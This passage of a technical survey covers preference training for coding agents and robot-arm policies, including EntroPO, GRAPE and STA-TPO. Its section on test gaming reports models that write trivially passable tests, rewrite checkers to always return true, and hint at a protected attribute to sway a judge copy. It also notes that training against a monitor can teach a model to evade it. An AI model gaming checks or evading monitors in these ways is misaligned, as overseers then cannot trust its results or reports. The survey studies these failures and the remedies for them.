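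$$\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\Big( r(\tau) + \gamma \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau) - \zeta \log P_\pi(\tau) \Big)$$

where $P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the attempt under the reference policy. In a deterministic environment, the policy alone determines how likely each possible attempt is, so one can maximise over the probabilities directly, provided that they add up to one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one attempt to another cannot help. The derivative with respect to $P_\pi(\tau)$ must therefore equal the same constant $c$ for every attempt:

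$$r(\tau) + \gamma \log P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau) - \zeta \log P_{\pi^*}(\tau) - \zeta = c$$

Solving for the probability gives the best policy:

$$P_{\pi^*}(\tau) \;\propto\; P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)^{\gamma/\zeta}\; e^{\,r(\tau)/\zeta}$$

Without the entropy term, $\gamma/\zeta$ is 1 and this is the DPO solution. With it, the exponent is below 1, which evens out the reference probabilities. Yu and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0.11$, an exponent of 0.91. If the reference policy favours one correct fix over another by 4 to 1, DPO leaves the odds unchanged. EntroPO moves them to $4^{0.91}$, or about 3.5 to 1, which raises the rarer fix's share from 20 to 22 per cent.

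Using this solution in the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that one can rearrange as

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\zeta S(\tau_w) - \zeta S(\tau_l) + \lambda \log \frac{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_w)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_l)}\Big)$$

where $S(\tau)$ is again the sum of the log-ratios. This is trajectory-level DPO plus a fixed number for each pair. The number is negative when the reference policy made the preferred attempt less likely than the rejected one, and such pairs then produce larger updates. A KTO version applies the same change to M-KTO.

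### Results on SWE-bench Verified

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. The agent never sees the tests used to evaluate its patch (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Some of these tests check that the patch resolves the issue, and others check that it breaks nothing else. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved with the KTO version, averaged over three runs.

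| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | EntroPO, one attempt | EntroPO, best of 16 chosen by selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 7.1 | 7.0 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 37.7 | 43.8 | 51.6 | 59.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 106B | 51.4 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 58.7 |

The DPO version did slightly worse with Qwen3-Coder-30B, at 49.8 per cent for one attempt and 57.7 per cent for 16.

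The selector discards attempts that ran out of turns or tokens, patches that fail regression tests, and attempts to which a trained verifier gives less than a 1 per cent chance of being correct. It then submits the remaining attempt with the most turns. Removing any of these steps lowered the score. On SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 issues, the selector instead chose the attempt with the fewest turns. Yu and colleagues argue that long attempts there often come from misleading issue descriptions. This rule scored 49.2 per cent, against 47.1 per cent for a random choice. Yu and colleagues based the two rules partly on what they had observed, so the scores with 16 attempts may be slightly too high.

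The gain from 43.8 to 51.6 per cent could come from the new loss, the new problems or the additional GLM-4.5 successes, all of which the preference stage introduced. No baseline agent was trained only to imitate the passing attempts from this stage, though this kind of imitation had been a strong competitor among text agents.

### Can so small a shift explain the gains?

Yu and colleagues compared EntroPO with M-DPO and M-KTO, which use the same losses without the entropy term. EntroPO did better with one attempt, and its lead grew with more attempts. Its attempts were also more varied. The researchers sampled ten attempts per issue, embedded each with a language model, and measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.864 for EntroPO's DPO version and 0.913 for M-DPO.

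A shift from 4:1 to 3.5:1 between the common fix and the rarer one looks too small to explain this. It raises the chance that 16 attempts include the rarer fix only from 97 to 98 per cent. Both fixes are correct, so finding the rarer one does not solve another problem. More variety raises the score only if it carries over to problems where the agent's usual approach fails. Variety between attempts also cannot explain the lead with a single attempt.

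The exponent affects exact transcripts much more than types of fix. If the log-probabilities of two transcripts differ by 100, the exponent reduces the gap to 91, which changes their odds by a factor of nearly 9,000. Much of the gap comes from wording and length, so the attempts could become less similar without containing more ways to fix the bug.

If the benefit came from this flattening alone, a higher sampling temperature should reproduce much of it, because raising the temperature also makes token probabilities more even. An exponent of 0.91 corresponds to a temperature of 1.1. Yu and colleagues tested M-KTO at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.8. M-KTO never matched EntroPO, and it got worse above 0.9.

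The change in each pair's weight is a more plausible cause. If the rejected attempt is long and its log-probability is 200 lower than the preferred one's, the added number is +2. The modelled preference then starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5, which shrinks the pair's initial updates by about three quarters. EntroPO may therefore help partly by reducing the influence of long, rambling failures, as DMPO was also meant to do. Yu and colleagues found that very large values of $\zeta/\gamma$ made the updates vanish, which fits this account, but no experiment separates the effect of the weights from the effect of variety.

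### The comparison with DeepSWE

Yu and colleagues also compare their agent with DeepSWE, which was trained with online reinforcement learning, producing new attempts throughout. They list 60.4 per cent for EntroPO's best run and 58.8 per cent for DeepSWE, both with many attempts per issue, and conclude that offline preference training can be more effective than online reinforcement learning.

The setups are too different to support this. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports training its agent from Qwen3-32B, a general model, using reinforcement learning alone. EntroPO started from a model specialised in coding and learned from a stronger model's attempts. The selectors and the software around the agents also differ. EntroPO's average over three runs, 59.4 per cent, is almost the same as the 59 per cent Together AI gives for DeepSWE.

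DeepSWE gained more than EntroPO from repeated attempts. It resolved 42.2 per cent of issues with one attempt, and selecting among 16 attempts added about 17 points, compared with 8 points for EntroPO, although a lower starting score leaves more room to improve. At least one of DeepSWE's 16 attempts was correct on 71.0 per cent of issues, so its selector missed a correct patch on about 12 per cent. Its score was therefore limited by selection as well as by the variety of its attempts. EntroPO's better-supported advantage is that training on recorded attempts takes less compute.

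All these scores are now far below the best. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports a leading score of 97.00 per cent on SWE-bench Verified on 1 September 2026. OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark in February, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It had also reviewed 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found that 82 of them (59.4 per cent) were extremely difficult or impossible to pass because of faulty tests or descriptions. A system that scores 97 per cent fails only 15 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. The most likely explanation is that it had learned the original fixes. Comparisons between training stages of one model are less affected, because every stage starts with the same memorised material.

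### Preserving several ways to succeed

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, published in September 2026, address variety among successful strategies more directly. They return to a decision in a successful attempt and have a stronger model propose other actions and finish the task from each. If several actions lead to success, the loss sets a target for their relative probabilities instead of naming a winner:

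$$q(j) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

where $y_j$ is one of the successful actions in situation x. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1, a much larger shift than EntroPO's. When one action succeeded and the other failed, the ordinary DPO loss applies.

They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on WebShop and two grid-world games, BabyAI and BabaIsAI. Strategy coverage is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts. The table shows averages over the three environments.

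| Method | Success rate | Strategy coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Direct diversity optimization | 0.76 | 0.40 |

DPO raised the success rate slightly but left the model with fewer strategies, which is direct evidence of the collapse that EntroPO aims to prevent. Direct diversity optimization improved both the success rate and coverage of strategies, but coverage also rises when an agent succeeds more often. Coverage divided by the success rate is about 0.55 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.46 for DPO and 0.53 for direct diversity optimization. The new loss therefore preserved most of the original variety but did not add to it.

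In BabyAI, $\alpha = 0.5$ did better on both measures than $\alpha = 0$, which makes the target completely even, and $\alpha = 1$, which keeps the reference policy's odds.

Ko and colleagues also replaced one action in successful BabyAI attempts and let the agent continue. The agent trained with their method still succeeded 75.2 per cent of the time, compared with 69.7 per cent for the agent trained with DPO. Unlike in EntroPO's tests, a higher temperature restored most of DPO's variety. At a temperature of 1.5, DPO's coverage was 0.39 and its success rate was almost unchanged at 0.67. The new method's clearer advantage is therefore its higher success rate.

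None of these environments involves programming. The method also has to restore earlier states, as IPR and CSO do. A coding sandbox might allow this, but restoring states at many points in a long attempt would take more compute.

### What a passing test leaves out

Tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. About one in five previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents turned out to be wrong, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80 to 62.20 per cent. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the tests for 77 per cent of the problems accept at least one incorrect patch.

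Correct code can also fail the tests. In one problem that OpenAI reviewed, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In a preference pair, its attempt would be the rejected side, and training would make a correct solution less likely. The same test produces the same error every time, so these errors do not average out as random noise would.

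A correct program can still be insecure, slow or hard to maintain. Kadam reports that leading agents write working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a security benchmark built from real repositories. A secure fix and an insecure one get the same outcome label if both pass the tests.

### When agents learn to game the tests

The problem gets worse when an agent can influence its own evaluation. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini 1.5 Flash model write ten test cases for a programming task and then the code. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the task. The score for the code depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed.

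Ordinary reinforcement learning maximised the sum of both scores, so the agent gained by writing tests that were easy to pass. For example, ten tests of a function that recognises prime numbers would be correct if they all used primes, but a program that always answers "yes" would pass them. The trained agent wrote tests of this kind, often with the same expected output for every test. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had prompted the model to program badly at first so that training had something to improve.

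The alternative is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). The agent learns to write tests only from the score for the tests, and to write code only from the score for the code:

$$\text{ordinary: } \max\; r_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{E}(r_{\text{code}}) \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max\; r_{\text{tests}}$$

When a coding agent writes its own tests and then the code, ordinary reinforcement learning can reward it for writing easy tests, because its code is more likely to pass them. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) removes this incentive by not crediting the test-writing step with reward earned later. Trained with the same scores, the MONA agent had a lower measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate tests. An overseer can still reward a step for seeming useful later, as long as the overseer judges the plan and not its result. Trajectory-level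 DPO with outcome labels has the same weakness as ordinary reinforcement learning, since it would reinforce the easy tests together with the code that passed them.

Comparing single steps does not necessarily help. In a second task, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan. Nationality predicted the right answer in the data. Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites, and the hints influenced the frozen copy's decisions. IPR, CSO and Davinci-Tool also score a step by continuing from it, so they could reinforce similar tricks.

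*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how gaming spreads through a typical training sequence. The researchers gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks it in another, and let them edit both. They could therefore compare passing the test with solving the puzzle. They collected solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept those that passed. In about 1.2 per cent of these (fewer than 200 of 15,599), the model had cheated, for example by making the checker always return "true".

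Without this imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, several more did, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles, almost always by rewriting the checker. The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that another model classified as gaming them rose from 3 to 38 per cent. Llama 3.1-8B did not learn to cheat even after the same imitation stage.

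These experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model can discover new tricks as it trains. A fixed set of preference pairs can reinforce only tricks already in the data, but these can include cheating, because a cheating attempt that passes its tests becomes the preferred side of a pair. Training in rounds would also give the policy new chances to find other tricks.

### Remedies and their costs

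The easiest protection is to hide the tests or make them read-only, which prevents an agent from rewriting them but does not make weak tests stronger. Khalifa and colleagues found that removing cheating solutions before the imitation stage worked best. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy. The filtering requires checking every solution against the true goal once, which is easy in arithmetic but may need expert review in a large code repository.

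Reducing the reward for detected cheating also worked and let the model keep improving at the real task. In this environment, a program could detect cheating by checking whether the model had edited the wrong files. Instructions not to modify the tests reduced cheating too, but the stricter version cut the share of puzzles solved to zero.

General training in good conduct may not be enough to prevent cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that a model still learned to exploit faulty coding environments after training meant to give it a stable character. Detection is more promising for overt cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), manual inspection of 400 submissions flagged by an automatic rule confirmed that all of them were cheats, though this does not show how many cheats the rule missed.

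Adding another automatic check, such as a program that looks for security flaws, gives the model another score that it can raise without improving the code. Kadam's review of 628 studies includes cases where fixes satisfied a code analyser but not human reviewers, and where deleting code earned a perfect score for maintainability. Kadam recommends judging the result with a measure that training did not use. The same caution applies to choosing among many attempts. Two Gemma models did worse on hidden tests as the number of attempts grew when an analyser's score helped to choose the best one.

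MONA does not require anyone to recognise the cheating, but an agent trained this way will not discover a good long-term strategy that its overseer cannot appreciate in advance. MONA also does not prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues discuss Richard Ngo's objection that a model may learn to plan ahead even if training rewards only immediate results. They accept that MONA removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behaviour.

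They recommended better monitoring for the systems of early 2025 before resorting to MONA. But they warned that training an agent against a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, because an attempt that cheats unnoticed is still labelled a success.

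## Robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models

Unit tests make a coding agent's attempts easy to label, but a robot arm has no such tests outside a simulator. Knowing whether the arm succeeded may not be enough either, because it can put a carrot on a plate and still knock over a cup on the way. For GRAPE, Zhang and colleagues had other AI models divide each task into stages and write small programs that score how well the arm performed them. These scores help rank the arm's rollouts for trajectory-level DPO.

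### From a camera image to arm movements

The policy is OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. At each step, two image encoders convert one colour image into visual tokens. A language model, Llama 2, processes these together with the instruction tokens and outputs an action.

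An action has seven parts: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of each part in the training data into 256 equal bins. Leaving out the extremes prevents a few unusually large movements from widening every bin. If the range for sideways movement were 4 centimetres, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. OpenVLA reassigns the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary to the bins, so the model generates an action as a sequence of seven tokens.

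This makes the probability of a movement easy to compute. With $g$ for the instruction and $u_{t,j}$ for the j-th token of action $a_t$,

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, g) = \sum_{j=1}^{7} \log \pi(u_{t,j} \mid o_t, g, u_{t,1}, \dots, u_{t,j-1})$$

For a rollout of 30 steps, trajectory-level DPO adds up 210 such terms. Explicit action probabilities also help online reinforcement learning. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) notes that they let PPO work directly with token-based models.

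### How GRAPE scores a rollout

If the instruction is to pick up a grape and put it in a black bowl, a vision-language model divides the task into grasping the grape, moving it to the bowl and dropping it. Image models then locate keypoints, such as the centres of the grape and the bowl, and GPT-4o writes a short Python function that calculates a cost for each stage.

The functions depend on the goal. For task completion, the penalty in the first stage is the distance between the gripper and the grape. For safety, a penalty applies if the arm approaches the grape from below or comes too close to an obstacle. For efficiency, the penalty is the number of small steps needed to cover the remaining distance.

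Such functions can miss obvious failures. In Zhang and colleagues' printed example, the second and third stages measure the distance from the gripper to the bowl, not from the grape to the bowl, so an arm that dropped the grape on the way would still score well in both. The printed safety function also checks only the gripper, so it would not penalize a collision between the forearm and an obstacle.

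If $C_i$ is the cost of stage i, the stage score is

$$R_{\text{stage}}(\tau) = \prod_i e^{-C_i} = e^{-\sum_i C_i}$$

Zhang and colleagues chose a product to reflect how later stages depend on earlier ones. But the product depends only on the total cost, so a mistake counts the same in whichever stage it occurs. The full score of a rollout is

$$R(\tau) = 0.01 \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, g) \;+\; 0.01\, R_{\text{stage}}(\tau) \;+\; 2\, I(\tau)$$

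where $I(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first term is the log-likelihood of the rollout under the policy that produced it.

In each round, the policy attempts each task five times, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring attempts form a preference pair. On the real arm, the policy first imitated 320 demonstrations, then made 75 attempts at 15 tasks. Zhang and colleagues kept 30 of the resulting trajectories.

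### What the log-likelihood term rewards

Zhang and colleagues treat the log-likelihood as the model's evaluation of its own work, and argue that a good trajectory should do well on both this evaluation and the external judge's. But the log-likelihood measures how typical a trajectory is for the policy, not how good it is. If two of the five attempts succeed by different routes, the more common route tends to be preferred, and training makes it even more common. This can make an arm more consistent, but it also reduces variety, which the game and coding agents needed.

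As in contrastive preference learning, a sum of log-probabilities also favours short rollouts. If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.5, each step lowers the score by about 0.049, and 42 extra steps cancel the 2 points for success. A failure that ended early could then outrank a slow success. More often, the term probably helps rank rollouts correctly, since an arm that fails tends to keep moving until the time limit.

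The stage score has a surprisingly small weight. If costs are zero or more, as in the printed examples, it adds at most 0.01 to the total, the same as a change of 1 in the log-likelihood. A single step contributes about five times as much when each token has a probability of 0.5. Yet Zhang and colleagues state that the three terms contribute comparably, and leaving out the stage score clearly hurt performance. The published weights are hard to reconcile with the results unless the software scaled the costs differently.

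The following results come from SimplerEnv, a simulator built to resemble tests on real arms. They are averages over familiar tasks and tasks with new objects, sizes or wording.

| How the pairs were chosen | Success rate, % |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 29.5 |
| Full score without the success term | 34.4 |
| A random success and a random failure | 34.6 |
| Full score without the stage costs | 36.8 |
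| Full score without the log-likelihood | 38.6 |
| Full score | 43.1 |

Pairing random successes with random failures added 5 points, and choosing the pairs by the full score added another 8.5. Preference training improved the policy even without the success term in the score, so the policy's more typical, lower-cost attempts must have been better than average. *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) relies on a similar tendency, using a policy's own confidence as the reward for reinforcement learning.

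Repeating the procedure helped little. The average was 43.1 per cent after the first round, 44.8 after the second and 44.9 after the third.

### Three hundred trials on a real arm

Zhang and colleagues tested each model ten times on each of 30 tasks with a Franka arm, using the same starting positions for every model. The step-wise DPO model learned from preferences between single steps instead of whole trajectories. The table gives success rates in per cent.

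| Tasks | Number of tasks | Supervised fine-tuning | Step-wise DPO | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 4 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 67.5 |
| New backgrounds or distracting objects | 8 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 55.0 |
| New objects | 4 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Other actions, such as pressing buttons or folding towels | 7 | 24.3 | 30.0 | 35.7 |
| Reworded instructions | 4 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Instructions with "left" and "right" | 3 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
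| All | 30 | 32.3 | 39.3 | 50.3 |

GRAPE succeeded 151 times in 300 trials, step-wise DPO 118 times and the supervised model 97 times. GRAPE's 11-point lead over step-wise DPO is nearly three times its standard error, if the trials are independent. The results for single categories are much less certain. On reworded instructions, for example, GRAPE led by two successes in 40 trials.

The abstract of GRAPE gives relative increases in success rate of 51.79 per cent on in-domain tasks and 58.20 per cent on unseen tasks, compared with the supervised model. The in-domain figure is the average of a 50 per cent increase on the real arm, where the success rate rose from 45 to 67.5 per cent, and a 54 per cent increase in simulation, where it rose from 28 to 43 per cent. On the 26 real-arm tasks outside the in-domain group, the success rate rose from 30.4 to 47.7 per cent.

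In simulation, step-wise DPO averaged 33.7 per cent and GRAPE 43.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in step-level preferences, which comparing whole trajectories avoids. Among the tool-using agents, however, step-level results depended heavily on who or what had labelled the steps. The robot comparison used only one set of step labels, so its result may not hold for others.

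### Safer or faster arms

Changing the cost functions changes which rollout is preferred. Zhang and colleagues trained separate versions of the model for task completion, safety and efficiency. In each table cell, the first number comes from the real arm and the second from simulation.

| Version | Collision rate, % | Average number of steps | Success rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.3 / 66.5 | 142 / 73 | 34.6 / 27.5 |
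| GRAPE, task completion | 38.6 / 59.5 | 132 / 70 | 58.5 / 42.5 |
| GRAPE, safety | 29.8 / 46.0 | 146 / 74 | 54.3 / 37.0 |
| GRAPE, efficiency | 58.5 / 57.5 | 126 / 65 | 51.7 / 38.5 |

Each specialized version was best at its own goal but completed tasks less often than the task-completion version. In one test, the arm had to put a white box into a black pot with an obstacle between them. The task-completion version put the box in the pot but hit the obstacle, while the safety version went around the obstacle.

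The goals also interfered with each other. On the real arm, the efficiency version collided more often than the supervised model, presumably because the shortest path leaves less clearance. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) defines two goals in reinforcement learning as conflicting if a small update that improves one makes the other worse. Even the safest version had a collision rate of 30 per cent.

### Comparing one stage at a time

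GRAPE uses stages to score a rollout, but its loss still treats the whole trajectory as one unit. In *STARE-VLA*, Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared individual stages instead of whole trajectories. They argue that an arm has to reach for an object before it can grasp it, and that some stages, such as grasping and placing, are much harder than others.

Fixed rules divide a rollout into reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. Grasping begins when the gripper touches the object, transporting when the object rises above a small height, and placing when the object is close to the goal. These rules require exact positions, which a simulator can supply. Each stage also has a penalty, such as the average distance between the gripper and the object during reaching.

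Let $\bar S_k(\tau)$ be the average log-ratio of the actions in stage k, and $c_k(\tau)$ the stage's cost. The loss for a pair with K stages, called stage-aware trajectory-wise preference optimization (STA-TPO), is

$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\bar S_k(\tau_w) - \bar S_k(\tau_l) + \lambda\,(c_k(\tau_l) - c_k(\tau_w))\big)\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the costs. A stage enters the comparison only if the arm completed the one before it. Averaging over steps keeps long stages from dominating, as it did for text agents.

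The costs are computed from the recorded movements, so training the policy cannot change them. Like the entropy term in EntroPO, they add a fixed number to each comparison, which affects only the size of the update. The update shrinks if the arm stayed closer to the object in the preferred rollout and grows if that rollout did worse in that stage. Xu and colleagues wanted the costs to concentrate training on stages where the two rollouts differ most, but the formula as printed weakens the updates for pairs where the preferred rollout is most clearly better.

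The experiments applied the method to two models, OpenVLA and the newer π0.5, which generates continuous movements with a flow. They covered four pick-and-place tasks in SimplerEnv and four other tasks in ManiSkill3, another simulator, including pushing a cube and standing a peg upright. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

| Method | OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | π0.5, SimplerEnv | π0.5, ManiSkill3 |
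|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.7 | 15.0 | 57.1 | 25.6 |
| GRAPE | 43.9 | 18.0 | 53.6 | 22.6 |
| STA-TPO | 51.6 | 20.8 | 60.5 | 27.7 |

STA-TPO did better than GRAPE in all four columns. With OpenVLA in SimplerEnv, about two thirds of its lead came from one task, stacking a green block on a yellow one, where the success rate rose from 22.7 to 43.7 per cent. This fits the argument for stages, because stacking requires both an accurate grasp and an accurate release. But the division into stages and the added costs changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

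Xu and colleagues found much smaller gains from GRAPE than the original experiments did, and with π0.5 it made the policy worse. However, they did not fully replicate the method. For SimplerEnv, they took their pairs from the rollouts of Octo, a different robot model, and labelled them by reward, mainly success or failure. GRAPE ranks the policy's own attempts by a finer score and collects new ones in each round. Zhang and colleagues also found only a modest gain when they paired random successes and failures.

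### Pairs made without new rollouts

Collecting rollouts takes time, and failed ones can damage a real robot. *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) avoids rollouts by building preference pairs from existing demonstrations. Its method, VISTA, addresses the problem that a policy may rely too little on the camera image.

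One way to measure how strongly a model's predictions depend on the image is to add noise to the image and calculate how much the predicted probabilities of the action tokens change. In 100 rollouts, predictions depended more strongly on the image in successful attempts than in failed ones. This correlation does not establish that weaker dependence causes failure, because a failing arm may also reach scenes in which the image is less informative.

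VISTA runs a point tracker on the demonstration videos and draws up to 16 tracks on the current frame to show how parts of the scene will move over the next eight steps. The policy must then generate the eight actions that produce this motion. In each preference pair, the recorded action chunk is preferred, and a chunk from another image in the same training batch is rejected. The ordinary DPO loss compares the two chunks, each 56 tokens long.

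The rejected chunk was the right movement in another situation, so the policy learns from the pair only that the movement doesn't fit this image. Training therefore requires no judge or success label. But the policy learns nothing about the consequences of its own mistakes, because every image comes from a demonstration.

The camera images a robot sees in use have no tracks drawn on them, so a final stage transfers the skill to plain images. This stage trains the policy with the usual supervised loss, plus a term that keeps its internal features similar to those of the track-following model.

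On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, VISTA raised OpenVLA's success rate from 76.3 to 79.4 per cent. On CALVIN, where the arm attempts five tasks in a row in a new environment, OpenVLA's average rose only from 3.31 to 3.34 completed tasks. A version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions improved more, from 3.87 to 4.02. Scores on both benchmarks are now much closer to the maximum. *GraSLA* (2026) reports 99.3 per cent on LIBERO, and *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) lists a model that averages 4.78 completed tasks on CALVIN.

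In an ablation, removing the feature-matching term lowered the success rate, and mixing track-following and ordinary examples in one supervised stage lowered it further. Neither variant replaced DPO with imitation while keeping the feature matching, so it is unclear how much the preference loss contributed. Learning to follow tracks might help by itself.

*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) used preference pairs to make a robot's description of its next move match the move it makes. A vision-language model turns a general goal, such as putting all the blocks in a line, into a short instruction, such as moving the green circle towards the green star. A smaller vision-language-action model then turns the instruction into eight steps of motion.

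A third network scores how well the motion, given the image, matches the instruction. It converts the image and motion into one embedding and the instruction into another. Its training brings matching embeddings together and pushes mismatched ones apart. For each recorded scene, the system generates several combinations of instruction and motion, then labels the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

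Training changes only the vision-language model that writes the instructions, using SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference policy:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - m\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an instruction and $m$ is a margin by which the preferred instruction should lead the other. Because only the wording changes, the system could raise its score by accurately describing a bad movement, which would make the robot more transparent but no better at its task.

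The results do not show a clear benefit. The average squared error of the motion was 0.045, compared with 0.046 after supervised training alone. The wording moved further from the human descriptions, with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, falling from 0.111 to 0.063. This drop may be harmless, because the human wording is only one of many correct options. The motion results are even less informative, because the generated movements hardly pointed in the same direction as the recorded ones even when the robot received the human instructions. Wulff and colleagues did not measure task success. Scoring the motion added little, since a standard image-and-text model that does not use the motion worked about as well when used as the scorer.

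### Comparison with online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning has produced much higher success rates in simulation. Liu and colleagues compared PPO, GRPO and trajectory-level DPO on the same pick-and-place task, and PPO did best. To give all methods the same information, they trained DPO with only a sparse reward for completing stages, not GRAPE's full score. They suggest that this reward made good and bad trajectories hard to tell apart, and that the recorded data differed too much from the situations the trained policy reached. Contrasting trajectories from the same starting state were also difficult to obtain.

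Their PPO training took about 42 hours on one A100 graphics processor. The resulting model performed better than one trained by supervised fine-tuning when objects, instructions or starting positions were new, and about equally well when backgrounds or textures were new.

Xu and colleagues ran online methods on the same tasks as STA-TPO. Their own version of PPO adds a reward for progress within each stage:

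$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $\Phi$ grows as the arm or the object approaches its target. Unlike the fixed costs in STA-TPO, this reward tells the policy which of its own new movements helped.

| Method | OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | π0.5, SimplerEnv | π0.5, ManiSkill3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier online methods | 92.5 | 70.5 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| PPO with stage rewards | 94.6 | 93.4 | 84.5 | 86.7 |
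| STA-TPO, then PPO with stage rewards | 98.0 | 96.4 | 91.5 | 89.9 |

The best offline result with OpenVLA in SimplerEnv was 51.6 per cent, far below the online results. However, each online run used 600,000 steps, or at least 10,000 attempts in SimplerEnv, while the preference methods learned from only 50 pairs per task. Adding the preference stage before PPO raised the final success rate by 3 to 7 points, which suggests that offline pairs are useful preparation even where training on them alone falls short of online training.

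Work from 2026 confirms that reinforcement learning can improve success rates but takes a lot of computation. On LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, *OmniVLA-RL* (2026) raised the success rate to 80.3 per cent, from 41.2 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. *LaST-R1* (2026) collects 512 rollouts for every round of updates, and the LIBERO experiments in *GIPO* (2026) took more than 10,000 hours on H200 processors. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the choice between efficient training and robust behaviour as the central trade-off for these models, and tries to achieve both.

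Many of the online methods, including GRPO, still compare whole trajectories, so they have the same difficulty with credit assignment as trajectory-level DPO. *PAPO-VLA* (2026) estimates which actions were planning decisions that mattered for the result and gives them more weight.

Zhang and colleagues used offline preferences for GRAPE in 2024 partly because thousands of attempts on a real robot are impractical. This argument is now weaker. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) compress a large model's internal features into a single embedding and train only a small network on it, while keeping the new policy close to the original. The robot then gets better at very precise tasks within a few hours of practice, and sometimes within minutes. If each of GRAPE's 75 real rollouts took one or two minutes, collecting them took between one and three hours, so online practice no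 longer needs much more robot time than offline preferences did.

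## Robot policies that generate motion by denoising

OpenVLA's token probabilities make trajectory-level DPO easy to apply. Many other robot policies, including π0.5, generate continuous motion by refining random noise, so training them on preferences requires a substitute for those probabilities.

### From noise to an action chunk

A diffusion policy learns to remove noise from recorded actions. During training, a program picks a recorded action chunk $A$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two:

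$$A^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,A + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

The noise level k runs from 0 to K, and $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from 1 to almost 0, so $A^K$ is nearly pure noise. A network receives $A^k$, the noise level and the observations h, and predicts the noise. Training minimises the denoising error:

$$e_\pi(A) = \big\|\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_\pi(A^k, k, h)\big\|^2$$

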